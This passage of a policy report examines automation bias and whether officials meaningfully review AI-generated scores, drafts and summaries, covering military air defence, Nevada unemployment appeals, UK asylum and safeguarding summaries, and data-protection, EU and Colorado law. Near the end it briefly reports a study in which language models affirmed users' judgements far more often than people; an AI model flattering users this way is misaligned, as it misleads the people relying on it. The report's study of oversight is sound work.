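Aegis and Patriot also divide control differently. An Aegis crew can set rules in advance that let the system fire automatically at some kinds of threat and leave the rest to human decision. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators could influence an engagement. An office with an arrangement similar to Aegis would automate the simplest approvals and require an official to decide everything else.

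The comparison is suggestive at best, because serious accidents are rare in both services and a ship with its own command team differs from an isolated battery on land. CSET also warns that efforts to reduce automation bias can work without preventing every accident.

In the best-known Aegis accident, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but in this case the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of its own mistaken judgement. Stress and lack of time can therefore also make people cling to a belief they already hold, even when the software's output contradicts it. This is consistent with the puzzle experiments if the crew had made up its mind before considering the output.

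### Identifying aircraft in a survey

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a simplified version of this job. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and the UK. The samples were representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did this up to ten times.

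Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and the results fit that prediction. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one measure of AI background. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall is less certain than the rise because few people had an extensive background. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

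Changing an answer is also a poor measure of automation bias, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. However, among people who did badly in practice, the share of AI-influenced changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that experience with AI can help people judge when to follow it.

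The survey does not isolate the effect of time pressure. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but besides adding time pressure, those rounds hid more of the aircraft and came later. The time limit applied to the first identification, so the survey did not test hurried review of the advice.

The West Point cadets, who are closer to professionals, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 of them with 702 members of the public from the original survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

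AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, so familiarity with AI does not obviously explain the cadets' advantage. Military training may explain it, but the cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and by then people had seen far more of AI's mistakes.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and it treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The totals behind it match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

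### From seconds to a backlog

The puzzle and pathology experiments both suggest that officials who are short of time will rely more on a recommendation already on the screen, but the size of the effect differed. The clocks raised the share of flawed advice that puzzle-solvers followed by 18 percentage points, while the pathologists shifted only slightly towards the AI. The pathologists had far more expertise, but their task was also better suited to quick judgement, since an experienced pathologist can take in a slide in ten seconds.

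Ten seconds is barely enough time to open a benefit claim and too little to find evidence against the recommendation. Lack of time could therefore lead office reviewers to miss more errors, even though it did not measurably increase missed errors in pathology.

Officials with a backlog can also choose how to divide their time among cases, which the experiments prevented. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real pathology department comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist or an official with a fixed shift can spend less time on clear cases and more on doubtful ones, but only if they recognise early which are doubtful. If the recommendation makes that hard to see, the official may hurry through cases that need more time.

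Air defence is a poor guide to how often officials will make mistakes, but it shows how organisations cause them. The Army made firing the default, taught crews that the software was reliable, and gave them little practice with cases in which it was wrong. An agency can make similar choices even when its officials have days, rather than seconds, to review a case.

An incoming missile strengthens the case for automatic action, because a Patriot crew that waits for more information may be killed. An official can usually ask for another document, as Home Office caseworkers can by putting a recommendation on hold, although this delays the decision. The delay can be serious for someone without income or a child in danger, but for most administrative decisions it is a weak reason to let the software's answer stand by default.

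Researchers could test review under a backlog directly by giving officials the same 40 closed files and four hours to review them. Half would have six minutes for each file, and the other half could divide the time as they liked. If the officials who divided their own time caught more of the known errors, agencies should measure their staff by the day or week instead of by the case. If they caught fewer, a minimum time for each file might be worth the loss of flexibility.

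## Drafts and summaries written by language models

Most of the software described so far gave officials a score or proposed one of a few actions. Some agencies now use language models to write the reasoned decision or to summarise the file an official will base it on. The Home Office's tagging tool already supplied a few standard sentences, but a language model can write several pages about one person's case.

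When officials write every decision themselves, granting a claim takes about as much effort as refusing it. When a language model drafts the decision, an official can agree by signing it, but has to write new findings and reasons to reach the opposite result.

Under the decision rule introduced earlier, a draft that saves officials work when they accept a recommendation discourages rejection as much as adding the same amount of work to every rejection. But an agency that introduces drafts may not notice that it has made rejection relatively harder.

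An official can fix a date in a draft in seconds, but changing the outcome may mean rewriting most of the document. Records full of minor edits could therefore look like careful review even if officials never reversed a draft's conclusion.

A summary shapes what the official knows about the case before they decide it. The official can check a false statement in the summary against the source, but nothing in the text prompts a check for an important fact that was left out. Only someone who reads the file or already knows the case will notice the omission.

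### Nevada's unemployment appeals

People in Nevada who dispute a decision about unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). The pandemic left DETR with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. In 2023 it began talking to Google about software that would draft the referees' decisions, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024.

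Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describe the procedure:

1. The referee hears the appeal by video, and DETR has the hearing transcribed.
2. Google's system analyses the transcript and the evidence, retrieves relevant law and earlier appeals, and drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim.
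3. The referee checks the findings and the law cited in the draft.
4. A referee who agrees signs and issues the decision. A referee who disagrees revises it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

Investigating a discrepancy could reveal faults in the software, much as the Home Office uses rejection reasons to find faulty rules. But signing a draft prompts no investigation, so a referee who expects to be asked to defend a revision has another reason to sign. The effect depends on whether DETR treats a discrepancy as a problem with the software or with the referee.

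DETR's time estimates have changed considerably. The first row of the table comes from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the second from Route Fifty, and the third from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

| Date of estimate | Decision without the tool | Software's draft | Referee's check |
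|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | Not stated |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

### Do the savings depend on a hurried check?

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent people in these appeals, told Gizmodo that the expected savings would happen only "if the review is very cursory". Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, later gave Route Fifty a reason a check of three to five minutes could be enough. He said referees had taken part in the hearing, "so they know what they're looking for".

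Shah's objection is right about simple appeals but too strong for complex ones. A draft can save writing time without shortening the review. On DETR's 2026 figures, a decision that once took three hours would take at most 35 minutes, including half an hour of review. But a simple decision that once took 10 minutes would now take at least 15, and the referee could save time only by reviewing the draft for less than DETR's 10-minute minimum.

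Even half an hour may be too little time for a complex appeal. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript of a five-hour hearing would be about 45,000 words long and take roughly three hours to read. A referee with 30 minutes would have to check most of the draft from memory.

Having attended the hearing helps with that, just as Allegheny County's hotline workers benefited from hearing the allegation themselves. It helps less with the law. Stanfield also said the software could find relevant law that a referee had never seen, leaving the referee only to verify it. But in DETR's tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents in an appeal. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says the agency has fixed both problems.

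The promised savings can put pressure on referees. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who consistently rejects drafts becomes "the bottleneck" in a process designed for speed. Driscoll offers no evidence that DETR has set targets or criticised slow referees. But an estimate can work like a target once managers plan around it. If they expect each decision to take 10 minutes, a referee who needs 35 will finish less than a third of the expected number, and checking the draft is the only part of the process the referee can shorten.

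DETR has less reason to hurry now than when it chose the tool. By September 2024 the backlog had already fallen below 5,000, and in May 2025 Stanfield described it as "pretty much caught up". The agency could therefore let referees spend some of the saved time on longer checks.

Language models sometimes state invented facts as if they were true, an error known as *hallucination*. Careful checking is especially important because, if a referee signs a decision that contains an invented fact, the claimant may have no way to get it overturned. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own.

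### What Nevada has deployed

Public accounts differ on when DETR started using the tool. Route Fifty reported in May 2025 that it was already in use. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a state technology award, reported a "successful implementation" that had cut turnaround times by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the tool, and that DETR was still testing it on old appeals and planned to introduce it in the coming weeks.

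The 2026 account is more credible because Sewell himself told the newspaper that getting accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The savings reported in 2025 therefore probably came from tests or a limited trial. They were also much smaller than the original estimate of a fall from three hours to five minutes, or about 97%.

The contract requires the software to make decisions that state workers judge correct at least 90% of the time. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the referees would have to find them. The test measures only the quality of the drafts. To learn how many errors referees catch, DETR would have to give them drafts it already knew to be wrong.

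DETR has since begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said there had been no review of the system's failures or of possible automation bias. In August 2026 a legislative committee agreed to propose a bill on government use of AI for the session that starts in February 2027. DETR appears to have published no figures on accuracy, revisions or checking time since the tool went live.

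### Right and wrong suggestions about food benefits

An experiment on a different benefit gives a better idea of how much a wrong answer can mislead staff. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, but do not decide who receives it.

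The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. They based the topics on mistakes that auditors find in real cases, generated the questions with a language model and had two experts confirm each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for an older or disabled person and no for other adults.

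Each caseworker answered 45 questions without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the caseworker.

Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. Chatbot suggestions raised the average score to 76% when 96% to 100% of the suggestions were correct, and to 57% when 53% to 73% were correct.

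Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions using the 35 questions that some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. On these, caseworkers were right 38% of the time with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds from 75%, although only four of the 35 questions were easy.

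These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. Over the 35 questions, which were mostly hard, suggestions would raise caseworkers' accuracy if more than about 36% were right. On the easy questions, more than 80% would have to be right, because wrong suggestions could mislead caseworkers on more questions that they would otherwise answer correctly. By the same reasoning, Nevada's referees may gain little accuracy from drafts that are right 90% of the time, because they specialise in the law they apply.

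The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often. They also rejected many correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65%.

The suggestions did not save time, although agencies often justify these tools by the time they save. The typical caseworker took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. The suggestions did improve accuracy, but only when enough of them were correct.

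About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but the results were similar when they were excluded. Participants were not allowed to look things up, which probably made wrong suggestions more harmful than they would be in an office, where a caseworker could open the policy manual. On the other hand, participants could reject a suggestion just by choosing a different option, while a referee who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite it.

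### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now gives caseworkers an AI summary of each case referred through its online portal. In October 2026 it published a record of the tool on the government's register of algorithms. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes that record at length.

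Caseworkers use the summaries at triage. When a caseworker first opens a referral, the system attaches a summary of key information from the evidence, with a citation for each point. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each.

That is three or four cases per working day, or about two hours per case for a caseworker with no other duties. Unlike Polish job counsellors, DBS staff therefore seem to have time to read the evidence, though some files may be very long.

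According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. The DBS lists over-reliance among the tool's risks and plans to limit it through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. It also uses automated checks to confirm that statements in the summary follow from the retrieved evidence.

Those automated checks can miss omissions. As Illingworth points out, they compare the summary with the passages the software retrieved, not with the whole file. If the software doesn't retrieve a crucial page, the summary can pass every check without mentioning it. The citations don't reveal the omission either, because they lead only to documents the summary already uses.

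An omission that makes a person look safer is especially hard to correct. When the Disclosure and Barring Service provisionally decides to bar someone, it sends them the information it relied on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can point out mistakes. If a caseworker closes a case at triage because the summary left out an allegation, nobody outside the agency gets a similar chance to object.

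The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. The tool is in "public beta", meaning staff use it on real cases while development continues.

The DBS caseworker also sees the summary before forming an opinion, whereas the Douglas County teams looked at the risk score only after their discussion. The caseworker may therefore look mainly for the things the summary mentions.

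### Asylum summaries: 23 minutes saved, but more failures

The Home Office has published a time saving and error rates for its asylum summaries. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview for the official who will decide the claim. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises information about conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the pilots of both tools.

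In a written answer to Parliament called *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) reported that officials with summaries took 23 minutes less to review transcripts than a comparison group, a reduction of 32%. Reviews must therefore have averaged about 49 minutes with summaries and 72 minutes without them.

Specialists checked every summary in the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials saw them, according to an earlier ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The pilot therefore could not show whether officials would notice a faulty summary. Even after this check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The 23-minute saving does not account for the time the specialists spent checking.

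The Home Office introduced the summaries across its asylum operation in April 2026, apparently without that filter. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports results from the department's disclosures. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed, and the other 19 are unexplained. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of about 15%, still higher than the 9% in the pilot.

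The two rates are not fully comparable, because the Home Office used different criteria for each. In the pilot, missing information was enough to exclude a summary. Since the rollout, specialists have scored whether a summary includes the most important facts, but a summary fails only if it is factually inconsistent or not useful for getting to know the case. The current criteria could therefore miss some omissions that the pilot would have counted. It is also unclear whether the 203 summaries were a random sample.

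Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth estimates that the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in that time. If 15% were faulty, there would be about 10,000 faulty summaries, or more than 1,000 for every report. Some officials may have noticed a problem and relied on the transcript instead, but the number of reports does not measure how often the tool fails.

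In the pilot, summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the tool simple. An official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it, which made checking slower. Open Rights Group reports that missing references also created extra work for one caseworker in the pilot of the policy search tool.

Ministers say that officials save 23 minutes and still read all the evidence. Illingworth argues that officials save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This may be right, but officials could also save time while reading everything, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, take fewer notes and reread less. The pilot's average does not show whether officials read faster or skipped pages.

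Asylum applicants are well placed to spot omissions in a summary of their interview because they know what they said. They can correct the transcript, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI.

The borders inspectorate is considering whether to examine the Home Office's asylum tools, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). In 2025 the inspectorate found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of them varied. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. It has promised to publish updated evaluations, which would need to include the kind of faulty summaries it removed from the pilot to test whether officials catch the tool's mistakes.

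## What the law counts as real human review

When critics question the Home Office's asylum tools, the department replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions. Whether that is true under data protection law depends on how the caseworkers review each case. A decision counts as human, and the ordinary rules on personal data apply, if an official really weighs the case, but a court or regulator can treat it as automated and apply stricter rules if the official only approves what the software proposes.

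In the EU, those rules are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Public agencies will usually need a law.

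The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, because an agency could pay someone to click "accept" on every case. European regulators closed this loophole with guidelines adopted in 2017, under which a token review does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2019 the UK's ICO added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not apply it routinely.

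An agency can prove a reviewer's authority with a job description and their competence with a training record. It is much harder to prove that the reviewer considered the relevant data in a particular case, and the outcome of a dispute can depend on who has to prove it.

### Uber's review team

Uber ended some drivers' access to its app after its software detected possible fraud. When drivers sued in the Netherlands, Uber said that a team of employees made each decision after the software flagged a case. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the first court accepted this account because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated.

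In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the drivers had argued on appeal that there had been no meaningful human intervention.

Giving the team formal power to decide was therefore not enough. Uber said its employees had this power, so the review must have fallen short in what they knew, what they examined or how freely they could depart from the signal. The two rulings also show how much depends on someone challenging the organisation's description of its own procedure. A benefit claimant will rarely know enough about an office's routines to do that.

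In a separate case, announced in October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, and Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The regulator found that software had deactivated the drivers' accounts automatically, so the case does little to show how much human review is enough. Public bodies may also face a lower risk of fines, because each EU country can decide whether its regulator may fine them.

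### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate whether people will repay. It argued that only the banks made decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected applicant might be unable to get an explanation from either organisation. The bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam appeal court had also treated fraud-probability scores as automated decisions.

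The SCHUFA case concerned private contracts, but a similar gap can arise when one public body calculates a score and another acts on it. The court's reasoning would also support Privacy International's claim that the Home Office's "harm score" was itself an automated decision, although UK courts need not follow EU rulings made after Brexit.

It is less clear how a court should measure "strongly". A bank or agency that nearly always follows a score may seem to draw strongly on it, but a low override rate can also result from careful review of a good tool's scores. A court would therefore also need evidence of what the reviewers examined.

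### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK has reduced the legal consequences of failing this test. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means if they tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

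Stricter limits remain for "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Without the person's explicit consent, a public body generally needs both a legal basis for the automated decision and a substantial public interest. Disability benefit and asylum files contain a lot of this data, so the quality of human review still matters a great deal in those cases.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament put the same phrase into the rules for law enforcement, in the Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The ICO's draft guidance chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains how the regulator interprets the phrase for other organisations. The table pairs the chapter's five criteria with cases from several countries in which a reviewer might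 have failed to meet them.

| What the ICO expects of a reviewer | Case that would raise doubts |
|---|---|
| Assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | Robodebt staff who processed debt notices without proper review |
| Can influence the outcome | Tagging caseworkers who had no form for ending monitoring |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | US immigration officers whose supervisors reversed their releases |
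| Has the training to understand the system's logic and limits | Polish counsellors, whose ministry kept the scoring secret |
| Takes the relevant data into account | Asylum officials who rely on a summary that omits part of the interview |

The ICO says reviewers should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain automated. In the hypothetical office where the official had time to check only 40 of 120 files, the other 80 decisions would count as solely automated.

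The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager may weigh the successful candidate's profile and answers, but reject another candidate with one click because of a low score. Only the successful candidate has had a meaningful review. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers adds that employers often did not realise this.

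None of the five criteria mentions time per case, workload or the design of the screen. An official who has too little time cannot take all the relevant data into account, so review under an impossible caseload should still fail the test. But an agency working from the list can confirm that its staff have training and authority without checking whether they have enough time.

The ICO's 2019 advice dealt more directly with choice architecture. It told organisations designing an interface to consider how reviewers think and behave, according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*. The ICO also wanted staff to have the incentives and support to override a system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) lists automation bias and a lack of interpretability as two risks the ICO saw in complex AI systems. According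 to Mondaq, reviewers who cannot interpret a recommendation may stop questioning it, which could make the decision solely automated.

The new guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the regulator's guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming".

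Under the new rules, an agency that cannot review every case properly could admit that its decisions are automated and offer human review to people who object. This might use officials' time better than hurried checks, because people often know what the software got wrong about them. But it would help only those who understand the decision, learn about the error and are able to complain.

### The older duty to inquire

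Data protection rules on automated decisions no longer apply once an official has genuinely reviewed the case, even if the software's advice was poor. An older duty in UK public law still applies in those cases, and it requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Lawyers call this the *Tameside duty*, after a case reported in 1977 in which an education secretary lost a dispute with a local council.

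Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils that use AI. The law firm argues that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from, whether they were relevant or how good they were. On this argument, a caseworker must still find out enough about the case, and a recommendation is only one source of information. A caseworker who had full authority to reject the recommendation could still act unlawfully by accepting it without opening a file that contains contrary evidence.

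The duty requires only reasonable steps, however. Courts generally let the public body decide how much to investigate, and they intervene only if its choice was irrational. A four-minute check might be enough for a minor decision, especially if the public body has good evidence that the tool is accurate.

More serious decisions can require more inquiry. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) discusses a 2025 High Court case about immigration detention, which suggests that the Home Secretary has a more demanding duty of inquiry than lawyers had thought when there is initial evidence that someone has severe mental health problems. An official who followed a recommendation to detain without pursuing such evidence would find the decision hard to defend.

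The duty could also apply to how an agency runs the whole system. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether public bodies can breach this duty, or their duties under equality law, by failing to collect data on their own administrative processes. If they can, an agency that never audits accepted recommendations might have to explain why.

The practical weakness is that someone has to bring a case, normally within three months. Asylum applicants who do not know that an official used an AI summary are unlikely to challenge the official's reliance on it.

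### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Data protection law and the duty to inquire are usually invoked after a decision. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires organisations to make good review possible beforehand. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use for benefits, asylum and policing.

The article requires *providers*, who develop the systems, to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

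Article 26 separately requires *deployers*, who use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Under this division, a provider can design an interface on which rejecting a recommendation is as easy as accepting it, and an agency can still give each official 120 cases a day. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. The wording on automation bias covers only awareness, which may not change much by itself. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, teaching people about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds.

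Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 set a later deadline of August 2030 for systems already in use by public authorities.

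The Act will not apply to some of the software in public offices, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Poland's points formula would probably not have qualified. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, but the UK regulator, the ICO, says in its draft guidance that software is not making its own decision when it merely applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

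### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's new rules include time in the test of whether a human review was real, and they require the organisation to prove that it was. The rules implement the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill covers software that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Organisations must tell people that they use such software, explain adverse decisions and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

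An employer might try to avoid these duties by saying that its managers made up their own minds. The state's attorney general made this harder in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. As *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains, the rules presume that a software-generated score, ranking or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the decision.

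In the rules' example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. This includes evidence that the manager independently analyzed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so. An employer whose manager simply hires the first person on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

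Employers can also point to decisions that went against the software, although overrides alone do not show that a manager reviewed anything carefully.

The attorney general's office published two possible standards in an August draft. According to Byte Back (2026), they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to match the statute.

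Crenshaw's objection has some force. Under the Act, an output has a material influence only if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, whereas the presumption can arise because a manager saw a score. But the Act allows the attorney general to create presumptions, and an employer can show what its manager did much more easily than a rejected candidate can. If the first Dutch court had used such a rule, Uber would have needed evidence for its account of the review, even though nobody contested that account.

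A stricter test applies when someone asks for a human review after an adverse decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". AI may not assist in this review, and the organisation has 45 days to finish it.

The protection is limited for now because the rules are not yet final and a court order in a lawsuit brought by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a rejected candidate cannot sue under it.

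It is also unclear whether the Act binds public bodies. It covers decisions about "essential government services and public benefits", which suggests that legislators had government programmes in mind. But its duties apply to "a person doing business in Colorado", and the Act does not specify whether this includes state agencies. A private contractor that assesses benefit claims has a weaker argument for exemption. The same uncertainty applies to public employers that use AI in hiring.

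Even if agencies are covered, two exclusions could matter. The first exempts fraud prevention technology, although false accusations of fraud caused some of the worst harm in Australia and the Netherlands. The second exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, but a summary that leaves out a crucial allegation can change a decision as much as a bad score. Nevada's drafting tool would be harder to exclude, because its drafts propose an outcome.

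### Does requiring oversight protect flawed tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green found that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as correcting an algorithm's errors. Because policymakers assume that they can, the presence of a human makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and for vendors and managers to avoid responsibility for the harm.

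Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human review. The public could then examine this justification, and the tool would need democratic approval.

Several agencies have given the kind of reassurance that worries Green. The Home Office says its staff consider every recommendation but has not published how often they catch a wrong one. Nevada's contract sets an accuracy target for the software's drafts but includes no equivalent test of the referees who check them.

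Green's first claim is too broad if it means that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. Allegheny County's hotline workers responded to families' records when the displayed score was too low, and Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries to children when teams could consult a score. But those workers had information the software lacked, so their success does not show that a job counsellor with five minutes per interview can do the same. These findings are consistent with Green's demand for evidence about each form of review.

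Another reply is that people can serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including giving reasons, taking responsibility, treating people with dignity and slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which purposes a human is meant to serve. An official who listens to a claimant and explains a refusal may be worth having even if they rarely correct the software, but the agency then needs another way to find the software's errors.

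The legal tests partly answer Green. If a token review does not count, an agency gains no legal protection by employing someone to click "accept". But this holds only if regulators and courts check how the review is done instead of relying on the agency's description, and they are often slow to do so. The fine against Uber, for example, came at least four years after the incidents it covered.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that human oversight is unreliable but thinks that researchers and the AI Act focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. On Banks's *relational* account, an official's ability to oversee software depends on relationships with colleagues, with developers and with the people affected by the decisions. A precise score or a fluent draft can make officials less likely to ask a colleague for advice. Over time, they may lose conversations that would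 have taught them more about their work.

Evidence from child welfare partly supports this account. Caseworkers in Douglas County wrongly believed that their model used criminal records, and contact with its developers could have corrected this. But workers do not always need discussion with colleagues to depart from a model's scores, since Allegheny's workers departed from them without it.

Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. This is a concern for conversational assistants, but it has little bearing on a fixed risk score, which can differ from an official's judgement as easily as match it.

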